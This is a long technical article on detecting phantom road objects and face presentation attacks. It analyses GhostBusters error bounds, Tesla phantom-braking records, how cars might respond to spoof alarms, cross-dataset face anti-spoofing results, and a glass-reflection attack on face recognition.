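The second figure fits the other results better. If the phantoms fool an object detector 90% of the time and GhostBusters misses 0.6% of those, about 0.5% of all phantoms get past both. A rate of 0.01% would be half an image in a test of 5,108. The 0.01% might be an average over the seven detectors at a less strict threshold, which would flag more phantoms but also some real signs, or 0.01 might be a fraction, meaning 1%.

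### How many false alarms does "zero" allow?

A test without false positives doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent genuine images is

(1 − q)^n

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, which is the usual 95% upper bound. If all 5,108 test images had been genuine, the bound would be 3/5,108, or about 0.06%. The real bound is higher because many of the images were phantoms and because frames that show the same sign are not independent.

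To see what this means on the road, assume that one in every ten million detected signs is a phantom. Nobody knows the true figure. A spoof detector at the upper bound would then raise this many false alarms for each phantom:

| Independent genuine signs in the test | Upper bound | False alarms per phantom |
|---|---|---|
| 5,108 (every image) | 0.06% | 5,900 |
| 2,554 (half the images) | 0.12% | 11,700 |
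| 255 (half the images, ten frames of each sign) | 1.2% | 118,000 |

The true rate could be well below these bounds, but it is probably not zero. The researchers chose the threshold using the test images. If they put it just above the highest-scoring genuine image, on average one in 5,109 new genuine signs would score higher, even in the most favourable case. To show that false alarms are no more common than phantoms, they would need to test about 30 million independent genuine signs without a false alarm.

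At a false alarm rate of 0.06%, a car that passes 100 signs an hour would have a false alarm about every 17 hours of driving. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the car responds. Showing a small symbol on the dashboard would be harmless, but ignoring a genuine stop sign would be dangerous.

### Attacks on the spoof detector

An attacker who knows about GhostBusters can try to fool it along with the object detector. The researchers tested eight published methods for computing misleading pixel changes, all of which assume the attacker knows the inner workings of the network. Under attack, GhostBusters was more accurate than the individual experts by over 50% on average.

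This comparison tested each expert alone and as part of the committee, which suggests that the attacks targeted one expert at a time. An attack optimised against the combiner and all four experts together would be a harder test. However, an attacker who changes pixels in a file has far more control than one with a projector, who can only add light to a wall that the car films from changing distances.

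Nassi and colleagues argue that each expert can detect spoofs that another misses. The surface expert may miss a sign projected on a smooth wall, but the sign may be out of place there, and headlights may wash it out. They concede that the depth expert helps less with signs than with solid objects, because real signs are flat. Their argument is weakest where a smooth wall stands in a plausible place for a sign, such as beside a junction.

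### Later detectors

The Japanese paper *マガイノクラシファイア* presents MagainoClassifier, which tests whether a person in view is real or projected. It protects a small drone that uses the object detector YOLOv3 to follow people. In tests with different projectors and projection screens, its area under the ROC curve was 0.996. At the chosen threshold, MagainoClassifier missed 1.2% of projections and wrongly flagged 2.6% of real people.

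A false-alarm rate of 2.6% is high for a program that examines video. If it checked 30 frames a second and its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm nearly every second. A drone can hover while it averages its results over several frames, but a car in traffic cannot stop and wait.

Muller, Man and colleagues, in *VOGUES*, take a different approach. Their program uses pose estimation, which finds the parts of a body and their positions, and compares these parts with the label from the object detector and tracker. A patch of adversarial noise that a detector labels as a person has no arms or legs, so the comparison should expose it. A good picture of a person has all the right parts in the right places and would probably pass. This check therefore complements GhostBusters rather than replacing it. (It was also VOGUES that raised so many false alarms over ordinary umbrellas in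 the drone tests.)

DeGhost and PhaDe, both from 2024, are two more recent proposals for detecting phantoms.

### What needless braking has done on the road

Official records of cars braking for no apparent reason give some idea of what can happen when a car treats a phantom object as real. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It closed the case on 29 June 2026. According to NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2026), the agency and Tesla had received a combined 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, or about 37 for every 1,000 cars.

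Drivers typically described their cars slowing by 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. The braking therefore ranged from gentle, at 1.5 m/s², to nearly the hardest a car can manage. Many reports mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. None of the reports in the summary involved deliberate deception.

NHTSA identified no collisions. A simple calculation helps to explain why. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but starts 1.5 seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by

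speed lost × 1.5 seconds

If a car slows by 20 mph, the gap to the car behind shrinks by 13 m, and if it slows by 10 mph, the gap shrinks by 7 m. A car two seconds behind at 70 mph has a gap of 63 m, so it is in no danger, but one following at 10 m could hit the car in front. A driver from Austin, Texas, whose complaint appears in WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*, worried about this risk because their Model Y sometimes braked as if in an emergency.

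The drivers also limited the harm, usually by pressing the accelerator to override the car, and none of the cars came to a complete stop. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so the absence of collisions is weaker evidence that robotaxis would avoid them.

Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, but NHTSA noted that complaints rose around recalls and news coverage, so the numbers partly reflect publicity. Some of Tesla's data matched its mid-2021 switch from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. This fits the idea that radar had been preventing some false detections, but doesn't prove it.

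The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

Vehicle rules and standards deal with parts of the problem. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, includes two tests in which the car should not brake hard. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, but neither test uses a picture of an object. An international standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but misjudges a scene, such as when a car stops for an advertisement. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. The same picture of a stop sign can therefore fall under either standard, depending on whether someone put it there to deceive.

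### What should the car do after an alarm?

What should follow an alarm depends on what the object would make the car do. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a displayed image of a pedestrian can cause emergency braking and a displayed speed limit can cause speeding.

If the spoof detector flags a sign that raises the speed limit, the car can keep to the old limit. If the alarm is wrong, the car merely drives too slowly until the next sign. A flagged sign that lowers the limit is harder to handle, because suddenly slowing from 110 to 30 km/h on a motorway is itself dangerous. The car could slow down gently while it checks a map or looks for a second sign.

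Ignoring a flagged pedestrian is much harder to justify. Suppose that one detected pedestrian in ten million is a phantom, and that a spoof detector catches 99.4% of phantoms and wrongly flags 0.06% of real people. The odds that a flagged pedestrian is real are then still about 6,000 to 1. Accidental phantoms, such as people in advertisements, are surely more common than attacks. If they made up one detection in 10,000, the odds that a flagged pedestrian is real would still be about 6 to 1.

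In the earlier example, a car should brake whenever the chance that a pedestrian is real exceeds 1%. If one in ten million apparent pedestrians is a phantom, an alarm would push that chance below 1% only if the spoof detector wrongly flagged no more than about one real person in a billion. A test of a few thousand images is far too small to establish an error rate that low.

An alarm can still change how the car brakes. Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a pedestrian 40 m ahead, and the spoof detector flags the figure. Full braking takes about 12 m, so at constant speed the car has 2.0 seconds before it must brake fully. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² in the meantime, it has about 3.6 seconds. By then it is 3 m from the figure and has long been close enough for lidar and stereo cameras to work well. It has also slowed by 26 km/h, and if the driver behind reacts late, the gap between the two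 cars shrinks by about 11 m. The car can speed up again if the checks show an empty road, and otherwise it stops.

This plan requires enough distance to brake gently or run further checks. In the simulations by Shuvo and Hossain, the painted car fooled detectors in every frame only within the last 7 m, which they call the "point of no return". At 50 km/h, that is too late for either.

### Where confirmation could come from

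The car can test a suspicious sign by shining its own light on it. The patent application gives a camera flash as an example of a way to light the object. As with headlights, a genuine road sign should brighten strongly, while a projected one should lose contrast. The test takes a fraction of a second and works best at night, when projections are most convincing. It would be less useful for checking pedestrians, whose clothes may reflect little light.

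Cars could also compare detections with one another. Nassi and colleagues expect communication between vehicles to limit the opportunities for phantom attacks but not eliminate them. Two cars that detect the same billboard from similar positions can make the same mistake, so a message from a second car is most useful if that car has a different kind of sensor or a different view.

A second sensor can also give false readings, as in the heat-lamp tests by Bhupathiraju and colleagues and the lidar simulations by Khan and Hasan. The road may therefore not be clear even when that sensor detects no one.

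A warning to the driver has little downside, and in the US braking cases drivers corrected their cars. But a phantom that lasts half a second may be gone before the driver can check for it, and a driver who has had several false alarms may press the accelerator out of habit. The warning therefore works better alongside gentle braking than instead of it. In any case, the car can save the video from the seconds around the alarm, which would help investigators and let researchers estimate how common phantoms are.

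### Dismissing a real person

Any program that can cancel a detection adds a new way to miss someone. If an object detector misses 1% of real pedestrians and the car also ignores the 2.6% that a program like MagainoClassifier wrongly flags, the car misses about 3.6%. Real people can trigger these false alarms without any attack. A cyclist in a reflective jacket may look far too bright in the headlights, and a person waiting in front of a poster has a slogan and a border around her.

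An attacker could also provoke the mistake by giving a real object the features of a fake one. Hau and colleagues, who developed the lidar check Shadow-Catcher, call this an invalidation attack. False points added to a real pedestrian's shadow, the empty space behind her in the lidar data, could make her look like a spoof. The team therefore tested whether Shadow-Catcher can distinguish a fake object from a real one whose shadow an attacker has altered.

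For a camera, the equivalent would be to add unusual light or texture to something real. The attacker would only have to make a real pedestrian look suspicious, which may be easier than producing a convincing fake one. The patent application cites the risk to real objects as its reason for accepting more missed phantoms in exchange for no false positives. It also allows the program to pass on a probability instead of a verdict, so that the driving software can weigh it against other evidence. If the software may use that probability only to delay full braking, and never to cancel it without independent evidence that the road is clear, the car loses some safety margin when a pedestrian is wrongly flagged but does not ignore the pedestrian.

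## Do the indicators still work on attacks the detector has not seen?

GhostBusters was trained and tested on projected road signs, so its results give little idea of how it would handle another kind of spoof. Face recognition offers more evidence. Researchers in that field have shared collections of spoof videos for more than a decade, so they can train a detector on one laboratory's videos and test it on another's.

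### Attacks accepted and people rejected

Researchers in presentation attack detection have their own names for a spoof detector's two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people it rejects. If the detector in a bank's app accepts 10 of 200 test attacks and rejects 30 of 1,000 customers, its APCER is 5% and its BPCER is 3%. In the terms used for road signs, it has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 3%.

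*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a NIST evaluation, treats BPCER as a measure of convenience and APCER as a measure of security. The operator of an automatic border gate might set BPCER at 1%, because attacks are rare and every false rejection needs an officer. A bank might set APCER at 1% and accept that it will reject more genuine customers.

Many studies report only the average of the two rates, called ACER, which would be 4% for the bank's app. An ACER of 50% is no better than guessing, because a detector that accepts everyone has an APCER of 100% and a BPCER of 0%.

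### How a live face differs from a copy

Passive detectors examine only the images the camera records anyway. Active detectors also shine light on the face or ask the person to do something.

Skin texture is a passive cue. Prints and screens lose some of the fine detail of skin and add patterns of their own, such as paper grain or moiré. A detector's resolution limits how much of this it can use. Many detectors work on face images of 224 by 224 pixels, which for a face 16 cm wide is about 0.7 mm per pixel. Pores are smaller than that, so these detectors have to rely on coarser features such as shine, colour and blur.

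Facial depth is easy to measure at arm's length, and some phones do it by projecting infrared dots onto the face. This exposes flat pictures but not masks.

A camera can detect a pulse because each heartbeat sends more blood through the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light, especially green. Suppose the change is 0.2 brightness levels out of 256, and each pixel has random noise of 2 levels. Averaging n pixels divides independent noise by √n, so averaging 10,000 skin pixels reduces the noise to 0.02 levels, a tenth of the pulse signal. The detector needs several seconds of video to record a few heartbeats. A printed photo has no pulse, and a mask hides the wearer's. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) cites a 2018 study that used this signal against 3D masks. A replayed video can still contain the pulse of the person in it, though compression tends to erase such small changes.

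An active detector may require movements, such as a blink or a turn of the head, that a printed photo can't reproduce. If it requires three movements in a row, each chosen at random from four, there are 64 possible sequences. A recording of one sequence has a 1 in 64 chance of matching on each attempt. Over ten attempts the chance of a match rises to about 15%, so the system has to limit attempts. A limit doesn't stop someone wearing a mask, who can make the required movements.

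Coloured light works in a similar way. An app flashes the phone's screen in a random sequence of colours and checks that the face reflects them in the right order. A picture on a tablet produces its own light, so it changes less than skin does. A flat print reflects the colours too, but more evenly than a real face, where the nose catches more of the light than the ears. Daylight weakens this test. A phone that adds 30 lux to the face increases the light on it by 10% in a room at 300 lux, but by only 0.3% outdoors at 10,000 lux.

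Near-infrared imaging exposes most screens because they give off almost no near-infrared light, so the face they display doesn't appear in the image. Prints are less predictable because some inks show up in infrared and others don't.

### Testing on another laboratory's videos

A detector can do well in a test without using any of these cues. If a laboratory filmed its volunteers by a window and its attacks under a desk lamp, a model could learn to recognise the lamp, just as GhostBusters could have learned to recognise street lamps. Recognising the lamp would not help the model detect attacks in videos from elsewhere, but a cue based on skin or depth still should.

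Researchers have used this kind of test since at least 2013. DeepPixBiS, a detector that George and Marcel published in 2019, shows how large the difference can be. In training, it learns to label every part of an image as live or fake. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained it on each of four public datasets in turn and tested it on all four. The table gives the ACER:

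| Trained on | Tested on MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 7.9% | 47.1% | 49.7% | 36.5% |
| CASIA-FASD | 33.7% | 2.0% | 30.7% | 30.2% |
| Replay-Attack | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| OULU-NPU | 46.6% | 38.4% | 45.1% | 3.8% |

The detector trained on Replay-Attack made no errors on that dataset and did about as well as guessing on two of the others. On CASIA-FASD it did worse than guessing, so whatever it had learned to associate with spoofs was more common in that dataset's genuine faces than in its spoofed ones.

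A useful detector may still have a high error on new data because its threshold is wrong for the new camera. If a sharper camera raises every suspicion score by 0.3, the detector may still give nearly all spoofs higher scores than genuine faces, yet reject most genuine people at its old threshold. The area under the ROC curve would show that the scores still separate the two groups, but ACER would not. An operator could then fix much of the problem by resetting the threshold with a few hundred genuine images from the new camera.

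Some real cues, such as moiré bands, also vary with the equipment, so a detector that learned them from one dataset may miss them in another.

### Do larger models do better?

Each of these datasets contains a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of training images, many of them frames from the same videos. Foundation models are large general-purpose models trained on millions or billions of images. A detector built on one might rely less on the peculiarities of a single laboratory's data.

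In July 2026, Lorenz and colleagues tested 24 image encoders, the part of such a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a final layer to separate live faces from spoofs. A month later, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, also adjusted the encoders themselves with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters, here less than 1% of the model's size. They tested 32 encoders on the same four datasets. Some of the results from both studies are:

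| Model | What the team trained | ACER on the same dataset | ACER on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | Whole network | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| InternViT-6B | Final layer | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| InternViT-6B | Final layer and LoRA | 0.7% | 39.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Final layer | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Final layer and LoRA | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT encoder | Final layer and LoRA | 0.4% | 19.8% |

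The last row gives the best result on other datasets among the 32 encoders, and the worst was 42.6%. An average error of 20% is a clear improvement on DeepPixBiS but still far too high for a bank.

Extra training improved both CLIP and InternViT-6B on the dataset they trained on, but on unfamiliar datasets it helped CLIP and made InternViT-6B worse. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have chosen the InternViT-6B with extra training over the original, even though it was weaker on unfamiliar data. InternViT-6B is about 60 times as large as CLIP ViT-B/32, so greater size did not ensure that extra training would help.

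CLIP ViT-B/32's error depended heavily on the training data. Its average error on the other three datasets was about 10% after training on Replay-Attack, compared with about 33% after training on MSU-MFSD. DeepPixBiS, however, performed at roughly chance level after training on Replay-Attack, so how well a detector generalizes from the same videos can also depend heavily on the model.

The team also plotted the encoders' outputs, with images that had similar outputs placed close together. Even after training, the images grouped mainly by dataset, not by whether the face was live. This is consistent with the models having learned a separate boundary for each set of cameras and rooms.

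Lorenz and colleagues trained each model on a single dataset, but a company could combine many. In *InstructFLIP*, Lin, Tseng and colleagues (2025) take another approach. They train a vision-language model with one set of instructions about the kind of spoof and another about the surroundings and the camera, so that it can learn to tell the two apart.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can also judge directly whether a face is genuine, without any training on spoofs. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, asked 16 openly available models to rate faces from the same four datasets between 0 (an attack) and 1 (genuine). The best model had an average ACER of 31.1%, and several were at or near 50%. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD but 47.3% on Replay-Attack,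 so a good result on one dataset did not ensure a good result on another. Lorenz and colleagues asked nine models a different question and got average errors of 35% to 50%.

These models have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and neither team tested the leading commercial models of 2026. Each team also used only one wording of the question. The results are therefore better evidence against using small open models this way than against the idea in general.

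Otroshi Shahreza's team then trained a small classifier on the probabilities that four of the models gave to answers such as "yes" and "no". This lowered the error on the training dataset for all four models, in one case from 31.3% to 16.2%, but raised it on other datasets for three of them. The team also reports that models they fine-tuned more thoroughly achieve state-of-the-art results across datasets. This means only that those models did better than competing methods, which had errors of 20% or more, so their own error could still be high.

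### A new camera or a new attack?

All four datasets consist mostly of printed photographs and replayed videos, and the newest dates from 2017. They differ much more in cameras, rooms and people than in the kind of attack. *Exploring Task-Solving Paradigm for Generalized Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing via Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that methods for improving performance on new data typically assume that the attack types stay the same. A detector can therefore do well on a dataset it was not trained on and still fail on a new kind of attack, such as a silicone mask.

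The NIST evaluation comes closer to a test of unfamiliar attacks. Developers could submit algorithms in January and February 2023, and NIST didn't tell them which attacks it would use. It tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine images and videos. In one task the algorithms had to detect people trying to pass as someone else, and in the other, people trying to avoid recognition. The table gives the lowest APCER that any algorithm achieved on still images when it rejected 1% of genuine people:

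| Attack | Passing as someone else | Avoiding recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or tablet, with its frame and the person's hands in view | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same images, cropped to remove frame and hands | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

Each figure comes from the best algorithm for that attack. No single algorithm was best at everything, so a buyer who chose one would get worse results on some rows. The zero for silicone masks is also based on only 207 images, so the true rate could be above 1%.

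After the test, NIST named only the attack types that several developers had detected well. The undisclosed types are therefore the hard ones, and the table can't show that unfamiliarity made them hard to detect. All of them had appeared in public sources before the test, so developers could have prepared for them.

The first two rows show how much the algorithms relied on the surroundings of the face. Error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases sharply, when the frame and hands were out of view. Software often crops an image to the face before looking for a spoof, as Lorenz and colleagues did in their tests. This cropping removes one of the best clues.

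Ngan and colleagues also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The sum did better than the best single algorithm on every attack in the first task and on most in the second. This agrees with the idea behind GhostBusters that different detectors miss different spoofs. However, the four were chosen partly using the test results, which probably makes the combination look a little better than it is. Some algorithms also did better with a video than with a still image of the same person.

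The evaluation covered only passive software, so it did not test systems that use infrared cameras, coloured flashes or requested movements. The US Department of Homeland Security compared passive and active systems in 2025. Paravision (2026), which sells a passive detector, announced that its product had beaten the best active system and was the only passive one to meet all the department's thresholds. If this self-reported result is accurate, every other passive system in the test fell short of at least one threshold.

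### A second face in a pane of glass

Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe an attack that none of these datasets contains. Ghost Attack is based on Pepper's Ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion in which a tilted sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that he seems to stand among the others. Here the glass is between the camera and the attacker's face, and it reflects a picture of another person's face from a tablet. The camera records a mixture of the two:

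captured image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × reflected face

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects. The researchers estimate it at about 9%. By the standard formulas for reflection, one glass surface at 45 degrees reflects about 5% of ordinary light, and the front and back of a pane together reflect about 9%.

With so little reflection, the tablet has to be much brighter than the attacker's face. The equation gives these shares:

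| Tablet's brightness compared with the face | Reflected face's share of the light |
|---|---|
| Equal | 9% |
| 2 times | 17% |
| 5 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 50% |

A ratio of 10 was the strongest setting in the experiments, so the second face never contributed more than about half of the image.

The researchers used 100 faces and tested three spoof detectors. The table gives the share of frames that each detector accepted as live:

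| Detector | No reflected face | Reflected face at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepFace | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.8% | 79.5% |

The study's main weakness, which makes the right-hand column less alarming than it looks, is that no living person took part. The "genuine" faces were photographs on a laptop screen, which the researchers used to make the experiment easier to repeat. A photograph on a screen is itself a presentation attack, yet the second column from the right shows that the detectors accepted 90 to 95% of them before anyone added a reflection. The researchers had trained MobileNetV2 and DeepPixBiS on datasets that include replayed faces, so this looks like another case of detectors failing on an unfamiliar screen and camera.

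Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that tests with people would not have changed their main findings, since the detectors accepted most of the laptop faces. But the study doesn't show how the detectors would respond to a live person behind the glass. Real skin might make the mixture more convincing, or the reflection might stand out more because a living face moves and the reflected face would have to move with it. In the tests they ran, adding a reflection to an accepted picture made little difference to MobileNetV2 and lowered DeepPixBiS's acceptance rate by about 10 percentage points.

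The study describes DeepPixBiS as a model that estimates depth, but Lorenz and colleagues, whose team includes both of the model's designers, say it labels parts of the image as live or fake instead. The study's experiments used no depth sensor either, so they provide no evidence that the attack defeats depth checks.

### Who does the mixed face match?

Getting past a spoof detector is only useful to an impostor if the face matcher, the program that compares the face with stored ones, then accepts it as someone else. The researchers tested five matchers at a false match rate of 5%, which means that each would wrongly match one in 20 pairs of different people without any attack:

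| Matcher | Frames accepted as a wrong person | Accepted as the reflected person | Accepted as someone uninvolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.08% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 20.35% |
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 25.34% |

The highest figure, for ArcFace, comes mostly from matches with a third person who had nothing to do with the attack. That might help someone who wants to avoid recognition, but it wouldn't open a chosen victim's account. Matches with the intended person were under 10% for every matcher, not far above the 5% that the threshold allows for any two strangers. (The comparison is rough, because the study seems to have counted only each frame's closest match.)

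At a stricter false match rate of 1%, AdaFace still matched the reflected person in 5.5% of frames and buffalo_l in 7.3%, while ArcFace matched them in none. The AdaFace and buffalo_l results are better evidence that the attack works, because chance would explain a much smaller share of these matches.

These percentages cover whole videos in which the reflection was weak part of the time, so the success rate at full strength may be higher. A system that accepts a person based on any single frame is also easier to fool. At the 5% setting, ArcFace accepted at least one frame as a wrong person in 99 of the 100 videos, and MagFace did so in 9. The results for spoof detectors and matchers are separate, so they don't show how often one frame got past both.

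The team also tested four morph detectors. A morph is a digital image that blends two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. When set to reject 3% of genuine faces, the detectors missed 16% to 61% of the reflected faces. Two missed more reflected faces than digital morphs and the other two missed fewer, so an unfamiliar attack was not always harder to detect.

Several active checks should help against the reflection, although the study tested none of them. A tablet gives off almost no near-infrared light, so an infrared camera would record only the attacker's own face. Flashes of coloured light would show up much more on the attacker's face than on the glowing picture. A polarising filter might help, because a pane at 45 degrees reflects about 17% of light polarised in one direction and under 2% of light polarised in the other. A filter that blocks the first kind would leave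 only a faint second face, unless the attacker used glass with a special coating.

### From faces to road scenes

The method used to test face spoof detectors can be applied directly to road signs. A team that has trained a detector on projected signs in one city could test it with a different camera and projector on other streets. To find out whether it works on new types of attack, the team could train it on projections and test it on screens, or the other way round. The error rates for faces don't apply to road signs, because the cues are different and the datasets have little in common.

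In a car, an object detector's box may contain a stop sign displayed on a billboard but not the billboard itself, just as a crop of a face leaves out the frame of the tablet displaying it. A spoof detector for road scenes therefore needs some of the image around the box.

The two fields differ most in cooperation. A face recognition system can prompt someone to come closer, turn their head or take off their glasses, and it can wait several seconds for a response. Someone who is wrongly rejected can try again. If errors are independent, a BPCER of 3% means that only about one genuine person in 1,000 would fail twice. Second attempts also help attackers. With an APCER of 5%, their chance of getting past the detector at least once in two tries is almost 10%.

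A car can't use a blink test on a pedestrian, and if it wrongly dismisses a real person as a spoof, it may hit them before it can correct the mistake. Most of the physical cues are also unavailable. With the car camera used in earlier examples, a face 30 m away is about 5 pixels wide, with about 30 pixels of skin. Averaging those pixels reduces the noise in the pulse example from 2 levels to about 0.4, which is still twice the size of the pulse.

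Road authorities decide what road signs are made of, so they can choose materials that help a car check whether a sign is real. Most signs already have a reflective coating that a car could test with its headlights, much as a phone tests a face with coloured flashes.
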